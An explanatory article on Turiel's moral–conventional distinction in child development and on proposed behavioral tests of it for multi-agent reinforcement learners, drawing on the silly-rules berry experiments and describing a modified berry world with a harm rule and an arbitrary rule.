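# Behavioral tests of Turiel's moral–conventional distinction for learning agents

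## Turiel's interview test and how learning agents acquire rules

The moral–conventional distinction is between two attitudes people take toward rules. Most people think hitting is wrong whatever the local rules are, but that a dress code binds only where somebody has set one. In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel built an interview that separates the two attitudes and used it to show that small children already have both. Behavioral tests of the distinction apply the interview's questions to artificial agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world they share with other programs and where some acts bring penalties. These agents can't answer in words, so researchers have to turn each question into an experiment on the agents' behavior.

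"Moral" here is the opposite of "non-moral", not of "immoral". The interview sorts judgments by kind, as one might separate legal judgments from aesthetic ones, and does not assess whether any of them is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* notes that Turiel's school and some of its critics have at times slipped from asking what kind of judgment someone is making to asking whether it is correct.

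### The dispute with Piaget and Kohlberg

Jean Piaget, whose 1932 book on children's moral judgment framed later research, held that children start out heteronomous, meaning that they take moral rules to be whatever an authority has imposed and being good to be obeying them. According to Killen and Smetana (2015), in *Origins and Development of Morality*, Piaget thought children move to an autonomous morality at eight to ten years, through dealing with one another as equals rather than through their parents. Lawrence Kohlberg, who was Turiel's teacher, extended the scheme to six stages. On Kohlberg's account, a child between about two and a half and six judges an act wrong because she knows it is likely to bring punishment, and "wrong" means little more to her than that. She separates morality from authority and custom only at the highest stages. Turiel called this the differentiation model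 because in it morality emerges from rules that the child does not at first tell apart.

Turiel had worked within this framework for years, and his dissertation, an experimental test of Kohlberg's sequence of stages, largely supported it. His doubts began with college students. In the *SRCD Oral History Interview* that Killen recorded in 2010 and 2011, he recalled that undergraduates in the Vietnam years claimed all morality was relative but were fiercely moralistic about war and civil rights. Kohlberg's coding system placed their relativism at stage two, alongside eleven-year-olds. Turiel guessed that the students were in transition, rejecting convention as arbitrary on the way to principles of justice. To check, he started asking about conventions and moral matters separately, and found that the ten-year-olds in his sample also saw conventions as arbitrary and changeable, but not moral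 issues. Because ten-year-olds already made the distinction, it could hardly have first developed in late adolescence, so Turiel went on to study children of five and six.

The dispute was about whether a small child has one idea of wrongness, based on punishment, or two, one for moral rules and one for conventional rules. No one involved doubted that adults distinguish the two kinds of rule.

### One interview, step by step

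Turiel needed a way to recognize moral judgments in children who might not know the word "moral". He took his criteria from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments are universalizable. Turiel read this as *generality*, meaning that an act that is morally wrong here is also wrong in other groups, places and times. Alan Gewirth had argued that people cannot escape a moral obligation by pointing to their own wishes or to an institution's practices. Turiel derived *authority independence* from this, meaning that the act is wrong even if those in charge permit it or no rule forbids it. The philosophers never agreed that either feature is necessary to a moral judgment, and later experimenters have disputed whether the two reliably occur together.

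Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, breaks Turiel's interview into four steps: a short story, a question about whether the act was OK, questions about other places and times, and questions about authority. Interviewers usually also ask for a reason. One stock story is about a child who pushes another off a swing because he wants it for himself, and another is about a child who wears pajamas to school.

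| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Was it OK? | No | No |
| Would it be OK in a distant town or another country? | No | Yes |
| Would it have been OK when your grandparents were children? | No | Yes |
| Would it be OK if the teacher or principal said there was no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | The other child gets hurt | It breaks the school's rules or upsets its order |

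The answers in the second, third and fourth rows, about whether an act stays wrong when authority, rule, place or time changes, are called *criterion judgments*. The interviewer uses them to classify how a child views the act. If the child calls the act wrong and still does after every change, the interviewer counts her as viewing it as a moral transgression. If she calls it wrong but changes her answer both when authority changes and when place or time changes, the interviewer counts her as viewing it as a conventional one.

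The last row holds a *justification*, the reason the child gives for why the act is wrong. Turiel expected justifications to match criterion judgments because he thought that a child sees what a blow does to its victim and works out from this that hitting is wrong. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, quote a five-year-old boy who gave Turiel nearly this reason in reply to the suggestion that a school might allow hitting. He said it would not be okay, "because that is like making other people unhappy". But a child's justification may not match her criterion judgment. She might insist that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher permits, and give as her reason that the other boy may hit back. Smetana and Ball (2017), in *Young Children's Moral Judgments, Justifications, and Emotion Attributions in Peer Relationship Contexts*, coded fear of retaliation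 as prudential, fear of getting into trouble as conventional, and only appeals to the victim's hurt or to fairness (with a few related reasons) as moral.

Smetana and Ball's study also shows how children answer the criterion questions when they can give graded responses. They interviewed 160 American children, nearly all aged four to nine, about acts such as hitting, teasing and unfair sharing. The children rated each act on a scale from −2 (very good) to +2 (very bad), with 0 for "just OK". They then rated it again supposing that the teacher had allowed it, and once more supposing that the school had no rule about it. Physical harm averaged 1.59 in the first rating and 0.85 across the two suppositions, so the children judged it much less bad under the suppositions, but still bad. The average child would therefore have failed a test that required the rating for hitting to stay the same. The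 classification needs a comparison with a conventional act, which this study did not include.

Earlier studies did have that comparison. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Turiel and his collaborators, among them Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, ran the interview on acts they took to be clear moral violations (hitting, stealing and destroying property) and clear conventional ones (chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name). The answers overwhelmingly fit the two predicted patterns, and most children showed the difference by their fourth birthday, often earlier. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* puts the number of supporting studies with preschoolers at more than 100. Stich has argued elsewhere that it is an open question whether the criteria pick out moral judgments as such, but he still calls the result an overwhelming victory over Piaget and Kohlberg.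 That seems right on the narrow point at issue, because children who thought of every rule as a matter of punishment would have no reason to answer differently about the two kinds of violation.

The distinction's early appearance does not imply that it is inborn, since a four-year-old has already had plenty of social experience. Nucci and Turiel, in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* (2009), reject the inborn reading of their work and hold that children construct both moral and conventional concepts out of that experience. They had looked for such experience in one of their first studies, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (1976), by sending pairs of researchers into Californian preschools. One researcher recorded each transgression as it happened, and the other interviewed a child who had seen it. The child's view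 counted as moral if the child thought the act would be wrong with or without a rule. A judge who did not know the hypothesis sorted written descriptions of the same events by whether someone had suffered an injury or other injustice, or only the social order had been disturbed. The child and the judge agreed on 43 of 46 events.

The preliminary results covered 98 events at four schools. Adults reacted about as strongly to moral transgressions as to conventional ones, with average intensities of 1.42 and 1.45. This matters for learning agents because a child who learned rules only from the strength of adults' reactions could not have told the two kinds apart. The reactions differed in who made them and what they were about. In roughly four-fifths of the moral events another child responded, almost always the victim, and often by crying or hitting back. When a child broke a convention, an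 adult was nearly always the only one to respond, usually with a command or a request to behave properly.

### Why seriousness has a weaker standing

Many later versions of the interview also ask about *seriousness*, or how bad a violation is. In a 1987 study comparing Hindu participants in India with Americans, the anthropologist Richard Shweder had them rate violations on a four-step scale from "not a violation" to "a very serious offense", and asked separately whether the offender should be stopped or punished. Kelly and colleagues, in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), list seriousness among the measures on which early studies found a difference between moral and conventional violations. By the age of three, children tend to rate moral violations as more serious, according to the literature review in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral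 and Conventional Transgressions*.

Turiel's school does not classify rules by how serious people judge a violation to be, although seriousness goes along with the moral–conventional distinction often enough to be worth measuring. Every violation is by definition wrong and open to punishment, so rating how wrong it is measures a degree, whereas the test is meant to identify a kind of rule. Stich cites studies in which participants judged wearing pajamas to school to be more serious than stealing a pencil, although only the theft gets the moral pattern of judgments. Deserved punishment is an even less reliable guide, since it varies with the circumstances of the offense. The children in Smetana and Ball's study thought that a child who hurt a bully deserved less punishment than one who hurt a classmate he merely disliked, but their criterion judgments did not differ significantly between the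 two cases.

### Agents that learn from reward

Kohlberg's rival B. F. Skinner, a behaviorist, held that people acquire moral values exactly as they learn to ride a bicycle, and that reward and punishment suffice to explain both. His theory has lost most of its following as an account of how children learn, but it has been extremely successful as a way to build learning machines, where it is called reinforcement learning.

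A reinforcement learner, or *agent*, acts in discrete time steps. At each step it receives an *observation*, usually of only part of its environment, and chooses an action. It then receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. Its *policy* is the learned mapping from observations to actions, and a neural network usually computes it in current systems. The agent begins by acting roughly at random. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, sometimes over millions of steps, so that actions leading to more reward become more frequent.

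When several agents learn in one world, the standard model is the *Markov game*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and Michael Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everybody's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. ("Markov" means that the present state and actions are all that matters for what comes next; earlier history has no further influence.) Each agent $i$ learns a policy $\pi_i$ that makes its own expected *discounted return* as large as possible:

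$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t^1,\dots,a_t^n$ are the actions of the $n$ agents, and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s resulting reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. All the policies appear on the left because each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The other agents are also learning, so each agent's environment keeps changing.

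In a simple example, two agents, A and B, gather apples in an orchard. A can steal an apple from B's basket, which gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1. A third agent patrols the orchard and, half the time, catches the thief and imposes a fine of 3 two steps later. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the theft has no other effect on A's future rewards, stealing adds $1 - 0.5 \times 0.9^2 \times 3$, or about −0.2, to A's expected return, while leaving the apple alone adds 0. Training will therefore push A away from stealing. If the patrol catches only 40 percent of thefts, stealing adds slightly more than 0, and training will push A toward it.

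B's loss is not part of this calculation. It would be included only if B could retaliate or if the designer counted B's losses in A's reward. Kohlberg's description of four-year-olds turned out to be wrong, but it fits A's incentives very well.

A's behavior may not track the fines, because the formula fixes only what training pushes toward in the situations that come up during training. How a policy acts in a new situation depends on the cues the network happened to learn. These might include the presence of the patrol, the sight of a full basket, or something no designer thought of. Experiments on such agents are worth running because the reward function alone does not determine their results.

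### Norms as sanctions, and the missing interview

For agents like these, a *norm* needs a definition that does not mention beliefs or obligations. It can be defined as a classification of acts as punishable or not, together with a pattern of sanctions that follows the classification. A *sanction* is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for a violation, and an *enforcer* is whatever delivers it, whether an agent or a part of the environment built for the purpose. In the orchard, taking apples from a basket is punishable and picking them from a tree is not, and the patrol fines only agents that take from baskets. An experimenter can check both the classification and the sanctions against a record of what each agent did and which agents were penalized. Because the definition requires sanctions, an agent that learns to keep out of a pond where it loses reward has learned about a hazard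 rather than a norm.

The definition does not require a punishable act to hurt anybody, so the patrol could also fine agents for stepping on blue tiles. Sociological definitions of norms have long had this feature. Nucci and Turiel quote Max Weber, who defined a convention as a custom that a group treats as binding and protects "by sanctions of disapproval"; Weber added that disapproval also largely upholds ethical systems. A definition based on sanctions therefore covers both moral and conventional rules, so the experiment has to test whether an agent treats them differently.

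Behavior can reflect the moral–conventional distinction. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule but not when it opted out of a conventional one. In the experiments it cites, they also held outsiders to moral rules but held only members of their own group to conventional ones. Killen and Smetana caution that behavior alone does not reveal a motive, because the same act can come from good or bad intentions. This caution applies even more strongly to machines.

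Turiel's questions are about hypothetical cases. A child who is asked whether pushing would be wrong if the teacher allowed it can judge a school day she has never experienced. Agent A cannot judge a hypothetical case, so the experimenter has to put it in a real one, by withdrawing the patrol or moving A to an orchard with other rules, and then count the apples that go missing from B's basket. No published experiment appears to have put the whole set of questions to learning agents in this form, and the request for a reason has no obvious counterpart in action. Even for the questions that do translate, the results are harder to interpret. A child who says that pushing would still be wrong has understood that the teacher now permits it, but an agent that keeps leaving the basket alone may simply not have learned that the fines have stopped.

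## A shared world with one harmful act and one arbitrary taboo

The published experiment closest to Turiel's comparison is a foraging game in which eating certain berries is taboo. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained reinforcement learners to play it in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). They published a fuller version of the paper in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The game has one useful taboo and one pointless taboo, with the same penalty for breaking either. Neither taboo forbids harming others, so testing the moral–conventional distinction requires a modified version of the game.

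### The berry experiment

The agents move around a small two-dimensional grid and see only the part near them, as raw pixels. Berries of 24 colors grow quickly enough that agents hardly need to compete for them. An agent eats a berry by stepping onto it, which earns 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and from 100 time steps after eating one, an agent earns only 1 point per berry. When an agent eats a berry, it can tell whether the berry is poisonous only by its color.

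Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. When a beam hits, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes color in the other agents' view but not in its own. If the beam hits an agent marked in this way, the shooter receives an extra 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group as a whole loses 20 points when the target is marked and 55 when it is unmarked.

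Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** No berry is taboo, so agents never become marked and punishing never pays.
- **Important rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule.** The poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo, with the same mark and the same penalty.

The environment set which berries were taboo, and the agents learned everything else from scratch, including how to aim. Each population had 12 agents, each with its own neural network, and 8 of them played in each episode of 1,000 steps. The researchers trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

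Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Discounting is a small part of the reason. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of its size. The larger difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which past action caused a present loss, because the agent has eaten many other berries by the time the poison takes effect. A 35-point penalty soon after eating the pink berry is much easier to learn from. In both conditions with taboos, the agents spent far less time poisoned. After the initial learning, they also collected more total reward than agents without rules, even with the losses from punishment included.

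Surprisingly, adding the pointless taboo helped. The researchers divided training into ten intervals and compared total reward between the two taboo conditions. The silly-rule populations had significantly higher reward in the fourth interval (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022), and the differences in the fourth and fifth remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. Late in training, these populations also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

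Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing and complying. Agents have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but punishing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. A second taboo leads to more early violations, which give punishers more practice. Punishment then becomes quicker and more certain, which makes both taboos easier to learn. Among the populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training did spend less time poisoned in the next fifth (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). The correlation was weaker and not significant in the silly-rule condition (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), perhaps because those populations all punished a lot early on and so differed little.

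In the preprint, Köster and colleagues varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28 and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. All three changed how much the silly rule helped (p = 0.02, 0.04 and 0.004). The rule tended to help more in crowded worlds and when the poison was harder to trace, but the trend was not steady for any of the three.

In 2022, Köster and colleagues added a procedure that resembles an interview. They copied agents at 20 points during training and switched off the copies' learning. They then put each copy alone in an empty room with one object and timed how long it took to eat or zap it, for up to 30 steps. Agents from both taboo conditions had learned to avoid the pink berry. Agents from the silly-rule condition also avoided the harmless taboo berry, though nobody in the room could punish them. The researchers used these probes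 to compare populations and found that agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poison more. Answering Turiel's question requires comparing how a single agent treats two rules after something about the rules has changed.

### Why the poison taboo is not a moral rule

A poisonous pink berry harms only the one who eats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral rules, on Turiel's account, as rules about harm to a victim, injustice or rights. A taboo on poison is more like a rule against touching a hot plate than a moral rule. Psychologists call such rules *prudential*, meaning that they protect the welfare of the person who follows them.

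Adults treat prudential and moral rules differently. In *Preschoolers, but not adults, treat instrumental norms as categorical imperatives*, Dahl and Schmidt (2017) asked 69 preschoolers and 30 undergraduates about people who broke a rule, and varied whether those people cared about what the rule protects. The adults thought that some prudential rules no longer applied to people who did not care about their own welfare, but that moral rules still applied to people who did not care about the welfare of others. Most of the preschoolers treated both kinds of rule as binding whatever the person wanted.

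Mistaking a prudential rule for a moral one could invalidate the test, because the two can produce the same criterion judgments. Dahl and Schmidt cite earlier findings that children see prudential judgments as less dependent on existing rules than judgments about conventions such as dress codes. A hot plate burns even if the teacher allows touching it. Similarly, an agent that had learned about the poison would keep avoiding pink berries after the taboo ended. It would appear to show authority independence when it was only protecting its own score.

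The agents in the berry world had probably not learned even this much, since populations without a taboo showed no sign of discovering the poison. Köster and colleagues call the important and silly rules "isomorphic" to an agent that has not worked out how the poisoning happens. Such an agent has learned that two colors lead to a hit, and has no basis for treating one differently from the other. Firing the beam is the only act in this world that directly lowers another agent's score, and no taboo covers it. Agents stop firing at unmarked neighbors early in training, but the shooter loses 20 points for each of those shots, so their restraint may have nothing to do with the target.

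### Silly rules and important rules

The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), whose definition of an important rule is closer to Turiel's idea of a moral one. A rule is important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another agent, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit. It is silly if compliance gives no one else a direct material benefit, as with a dress code, though people may still care deeply about it. Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, which does little for the arrows. The villagers mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialize with them.

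Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a group whose members repeatedly meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander, together with an outsider who may break a rule. Under an important rule the victim gains an amount $R$ if the outsider complies and loses $R$ if he doesn't. Under a silly rule the victim gains and loses nothing. The outsider complies exactly when the bystander is someone who punishes violations. If a fraction $\theta$ of the members are punishers, a victim's average payoff from an important encounter, before any cost of punishing, is

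$$\theta R-(1-\theta)R=(2\theta-1)R,$$

so membership can pay only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know $\theta$. They estimate it from the encounters they have, and may leave the group for good.

Silly encounters are added to the important ones, and each shows a member whether one more bystander is a punisher. However, punishers lose a little payoff in every encounter by signaling that they will punish. The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members who were unsure of $\theta$, when 60 percent were in fact punishers. When signaling reduced payoffs only slightly and there were nine silly encounters for every important one, about 75 percent of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 percent were punishers, so that leaving was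 the better choice, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When members were already confident about $\theta$, silly rules only reduced payoffs, and groups with more of them were more likely to shrink and collapse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI system needs to tell the two kinds of rule apart. A system that did not would expect important rules to vary from place to place as freely as silly ones, and it would cut back on both equally readily when following every rule became too burdensome. These errors correspond roughly to Turiel's criteria of generality and seriousness. But the simulation could not test whether an agent draws the distinction by itself, because the members know from the start which rules are important and the outsider follows the same fixed policy for both.

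Later work has concentrated on how agents learn rules. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from publicly visible penalties what their group disapproves of. The newest test environments, presented in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Reading the Room* (2026), contain 50 and 48 norms respectively. These norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't succeed by recalling rules it already knows. That makes sense for measuring learning, but it leaves out the harmful act that Turiel's comparison requires.

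### A berry world with a victim

The later tests use a proposed world that nobody appears to have built. It keeps the grid and the ordinary berries worth 4 points, but drops the poison and the beam. Red, yellow, blue and white berries are worth 6 points each. When an agent eats a red or yellow berry, another agent immediately loses 6 points, but eating a blue or white one harms no one. Red and blue berries are taboo, and a patrol that is part of the environment punishes half of all violations with a 12-point fine, five steps after the violation. The exact numbers don't matter much, as long as they are the same for both taboos.

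| | Sanctioned | Unsanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs another agent 6 points** | Red: the *harm rule* | Yellow |
| **Costs nobody anything** | Blue: the *arbitrary rule* | White |

This is a 2 × 2 design, because it crosses two yes-or-no factors: whether the act is harmful and whether it brings sanctions.

An agent must be able to learn that red berries hurt someone, or it will again be unable to tell the two rules apart. One way is to briefly show a small square to both the eater and the victim whenever a red or yellow berry takes points from the victim. Blue and white berries take no points from anyone, and they produce a circle of the same size that appears to the eater and one other agent. Every agent will sometimes be a victim, so it can learn that a square accompanies a loss of 6 points. It also sees a square each time it eats a red berry. The environment should draw the victim at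 random from the whole map. If victims were always nearby agents, an agent might avoid red berries for its own safety, which would make the harm rule prudential. Even with random victims, an agent might avoid red berries only because squares have accompanied its own losses.

The incentives for the two taboo berries are equal. An agent could nearly always eat an ordinary berry instead, so a special berry is worth 2 extra points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected fine for a red or blue berry is $0.5 \times 0.99^5 \times 12$, or about 5.7 points. Eating either one therefore loses the agent about 3.7 points compared with an ordinary berry, while eating a yellow or white one gains it 2. These sums don't include the victim's 6-point loss, so an agent that learns only from its own reward will probably treat red and blue alike whatever happens to the fines. A designer could also build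 an agent whose reward includes the losses of others, and check that the tests detect the difference.

The yellow berries, which harm others but carry no fine, help to explain any difference in how an agent treats red and blue berries. Suppose an agent goes back to eating blue berries after the fines stop but still avoids red ones. If it also avoided yellow berries all along, it avoids acts that hurt others whether or not a rule forbids them, much as Turiel's children condemned hitting even in a school with no rule against it. If it ate yellow berries freely, harm affected only how well it kept a rule it had learned from fines. An experiment with only the two taboo berries would not distinguish these cases.

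Research on children has already varied whether an act is harmful while keeping the act the same. In *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norm violations*, Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had 48 pairs of five-year-olds play a game with a puppet in which they could win a reward by collecting at least seven of ten marbles. The puppet then put four of the marbles into a box that was not part of the game. In one condition the children could easily take them out, so the puppet had only played the game wrongly. In the other they could not get the marbles back, so the reward was lost. The children used words like "must" and "wrong" about equally often in the two conditions, but they reported the puppet to the experimenter only when the reward was lost. They were also more upset then and tried more often to stop the puppet. The same was true when the reward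 was for children in another kindergarten, although the pairs intervened more often to save their own.

The box that kept the marbles was always the larger, opaque one. Its size probably didn't upset the five-year-olds, but a neural network may respond to any cue that coincides with harm. The experimenter should therefore reassign the colors and signals in the berry world for each new population, so that red is the harmful taboo berry in some populations and the harmless one in others.

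In these experiments, *harm* means only a stipulated loss that one agent's act causes to another, here 6 points of reward. This may not be harm in the ordinary sense, because reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a network, and nothing in the setup requires that losing some of it be bad for anyone. The stipulated meaning is enough for the tests, which measure whether the eater's behavior depends on what happens to the other agent's reward. Hardecker and colleagues also counted a lost reward as harm, even though the children in their study had not yet received it. But those children presumably wanted the reward, and one can't assume anything similar of a small neural network. A positive result would therefore show that an agent is sensitive to losses of a certain kind, but not that it recognizes harm.

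### Matching the two rules

When agents treat red and blue berries differently, the experimenter can attribute this to the harm only if the two rules are alike in everything else that affects learning.

| What to match | Setting for both taboo berries | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 6 points per berry | Agents return sooner to the better-paid berry when fines stop |
| Frequency | Equal numbers, growing back at the same rate | Agents get more practice with one rule and learn it better |
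| Visibility | Equally distinct colors and signals, equally visible to the patrol | Agents recognize one kind of violation more easily, or get away with it more often |
| Chance of a sanction | Half of all violations | Agents take longer to notice the end of fines that were rare to begin with |
| Size of the sanction | 12 points | The larger fine leaves a stronger avoidance |
| Delay | Five steps | Agents have more trouble connecting the later fine to its cause |

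The berry experiment gives direct reasons to worry about two of these. Agents learned from an immediate loss but not from one that came 100 steps late, and increasing the number of violations was enough to make whole populations better at enforcing and keeping rules. If red berries were more common than blue ones, agents might avoid red more strongly just because they had more practice with it.

Sanctions are not well matched outside the laboratory. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that mothers used more direct commands and physically held infants back more often when the infants were harming someone than when they were endangering themselves or causing inconvenience. Mothers were also less likely to step in before a harmful act was complete. A learner raised this way could treat harmful acts as special just because the reactions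 to them were stronger or came at a different moment.

The source of the sanction can differ too. In the preschools that Nucci and Turiel observed, the victim usually responded to a moral transgression and an adult to a conventional one. If victims in the berry world could strike back, eating a red berry would risk two penalties and eating a blue one would risk only one. The modified world therefore has no beam, and only the patrol issues fines. The drawback is that agents no longer learn to enforce rules, the behavior that most interested Köster and colleagues. But in their world, the chance of punishment kept changing as the agents' aim improved, and a punisher gained 15 points for hitting a violator, so bystanders could profit when someone broke the silly rule. For a clean comparison, the patrol should earn nothing, so that eating a blue berry leaves everyone else's score unchanged.

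Equal settings do not guarantee equal experience, because the agents decide what they eat. An agent that tries many blue berries early in training will be fined often for blue, and may avoid it more strongly from then on. Experimenters should record the fines each agent actually received, as well as the probability they set. They should also treat each population as a single data point, as Köster and colleagues did, because agents that learn together affect one another's results and so are not independent tests.

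### The contrast score

Each later test trains agents in this world, changes one thing, and measures whether they treat the two taboo berries differently afterward. The measure is the *violation rate*, the share of occasions on which an agent eats a berry of a given color when one is within easy reach. Writing $v_H$ for the violation rate on the harm rule and $v_A$ for the rate on the arbitrary rule, the contrast score is

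$$C=\left(v_H^{\text{after}}-v_H^{\text{before}}\right)-\left(v_A^{\text{after}}-v_A^{\text{before}}\right).$$

The score for each test is the change in behavior toward the harm rule after the intervention, minus the change toward the arbitrary rule. A negative score means that the intervention weakened the harm rule less than the arbitrary one. An agent's *profile* is its set of scores from all the tests.

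Suppose the intervention is to withdraw the patrol, and the agents then eat the four berries at the following invented rates.

| Berry | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (harm rule) | 4% | 20% | +16 |
| Blue (arbitrary rule) | 5% | 65% | +60 |
| Yellow (harmful, no rule) | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| White (harmless, no rule) | 72% | 73% | +1 |

The contrast score is 16 − 60, or −44 percentage points. The same subtraction for yellow and white gives 0, so withdrawing the patrol did not make the agents warier of harmful berries in general. They ate yellow berries almost as freely as white ones throughout. These agents would have obeyed a rule against harm much better than an arbitrary one but shown no reluctance to cause harm that no rule had covered, a combination that would be very odd in a child.

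A score of zero is ambiguous. Both violation rates may have risen by 60 points, as expected of agents that had only been responding to fines. Or neither rate may have changed, because the agents have a fixed habit or haven't noticed that the patrol is gone. Researchers should therefore report both changes along with the score.

The score can also mislead when the two rules start from different violation rates. Suppose violations of the harm rule rise from 1 to 10 percent and violations of the arbitrary rule from 10 to 40 percent. The score is 9 − 30, or −21 points, which suggests that the harm rule held up better. But violations of the harm rule increased tenfold and those of the arbitrary rule only fourfold, which suggests the opposite. Neither way of counting is the correct one. Training the agents until they break both rules about equally often, before intervening, avoids the problem.

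## Authority independence: removing enforcers and lifting the rule

Turiel's question about authority changes both whether an act is allowed and whether a child can expect punishment for it, as when the principal says there is no rule against hitting. In daily life, one often changes without the other. A pupil who chews gum while the teacher is out of the room will probably get away with it, but she knows it isn't allowed.

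The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second version of the question, whether pushing would be wrong at another school that had no rule against it. This version changes the place as well as the rule, so only the question about the principal's permission tests authority by itself. Neither version specifies whether anyone is present to punish pushing.

With learning agents, an experimenter can end enforcement without any sign that the rule has changed, or lift the rule while the enforcer stays. Researchers have run parts of these experiments, but the full designs below are proposals.

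### Four ways to end enforcement

In Köster and colleagues' berry game, punishment depends on agents that punish, a working beam, a reward for hitting violators and a mark that identifies them. An experimenter can remove any one of these after training.

| What the experimenter removes | What happens to punishment | What a violator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The punishing agents | It stops at once | The other agents are gone |
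| Their ability to punish | It stops at once | Nothing, until it breaks a rule and no beam comes |
| The reward for hitting violators | It fades as punishers learn that it no longer pays | Beams become rarer |
| The mark on violators | It loses its target, and probably fades | Beams no longer follow violations |

Removing the punishing agents is the simplest change, but it can make the comparison invalid if it also removes the potential victims. Köster and colleagues tested their agents alone in a room, which worked for a poisonous berry. It would not work for a harm rule, because a lone agent hurts nobody by eating a red berry, so even an agent that avoids hurting others has no reason to avoid the berry. In the proposed berry world, the patrol is separate from the agents that can be victims, so the experimenter can remove only the patrol.

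The patrol could also keep to its route but stop issuing fines. Agents would then see nothing unusual, and could discover the change only by eating a taboo berry and getting no fine. If they start eating blue berries as soon as the patrol disappears, but take much longer when it stays but issues no fines, their compliance depended on seeing the patrol.

Withdrawing the reward for punishing ends enforcement only if the punishers are still learning. They will gradually stop because every hit then loses them reward, but punishers with fixed policies will keep firing.

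In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues compared groups with and without such a reward, using Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colors. Berries ripen faster the more one color dominates the map, so everyone gains if all agents plant the same color, but planting itself earns nothing. When zapping a neighbor brought the shooter neither reward nor penalty, the agents never settled on a color. In another condition, agents were colored red if they had last planted red berries. A hidden rule gave shooters a net 10 points for zapping an agent that wasn't red and took away 10 points for zapping one that was. One color then came to make up more than 95 percent of the berries. Each group trained under a single condition from the start, so the comparison shows that the reward helps to establish a rule, but not how long an established rule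 would last without it.

Without the mark, punishers can still fire but can't tell whom to hit. Hitting an unmarked agent never earns a reward, so they should soon stop firing. The patrol in the proposed world needs neither a reward nor a mark, so testing the last two procedures would require a version of that world in which agents punish one another.

### A permission signal

To lift a rule, the experimenter needs a way to tell agents that an act is now allowed. One possibility is a panel at the edge of every agent's view. While the panel shows a color, the patrol doesn't fine anyone for eating berries of that color.

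Before the test, the agents have to learn what the panel means from rules other than the ones being tested. If the panel showed red and blue during training, the agents would learn to eat those berries when it lit up, and the test would only measure that training. So the world needs extra taboo colors for practice. Eating green or purple berries could take 6 points from another agent, as eating red ones does, and eating orange or brown berries could take no points from anyone, as with blue ones. The panel shows each practice color from time to time during training. It shows red or blue only in the test, with the patrol still present.

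Half the practice colors should mark harmful berries and half harmless ones. If all of them were harmless, agents might learn that permission covers only harmless berries. They would then leave red berries alone because they had never seen a harmful berry permitted. Including harmful berries doesn't predetermine the result, because an agent that learns only from its own reward will learn to eat them when the panel permits it, while one whose reward includes enough of the victim's loss will keep avoiding them.

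A network might also memorize what to do for each practice color without learning what the panel means in general. If agents leave blue berries alone while the panel shows blue, they probably have not understood the permission, so their restraint toward red is not evidence about authority independence. Using dozens of practice colors instead of four would make memorizing less likely.

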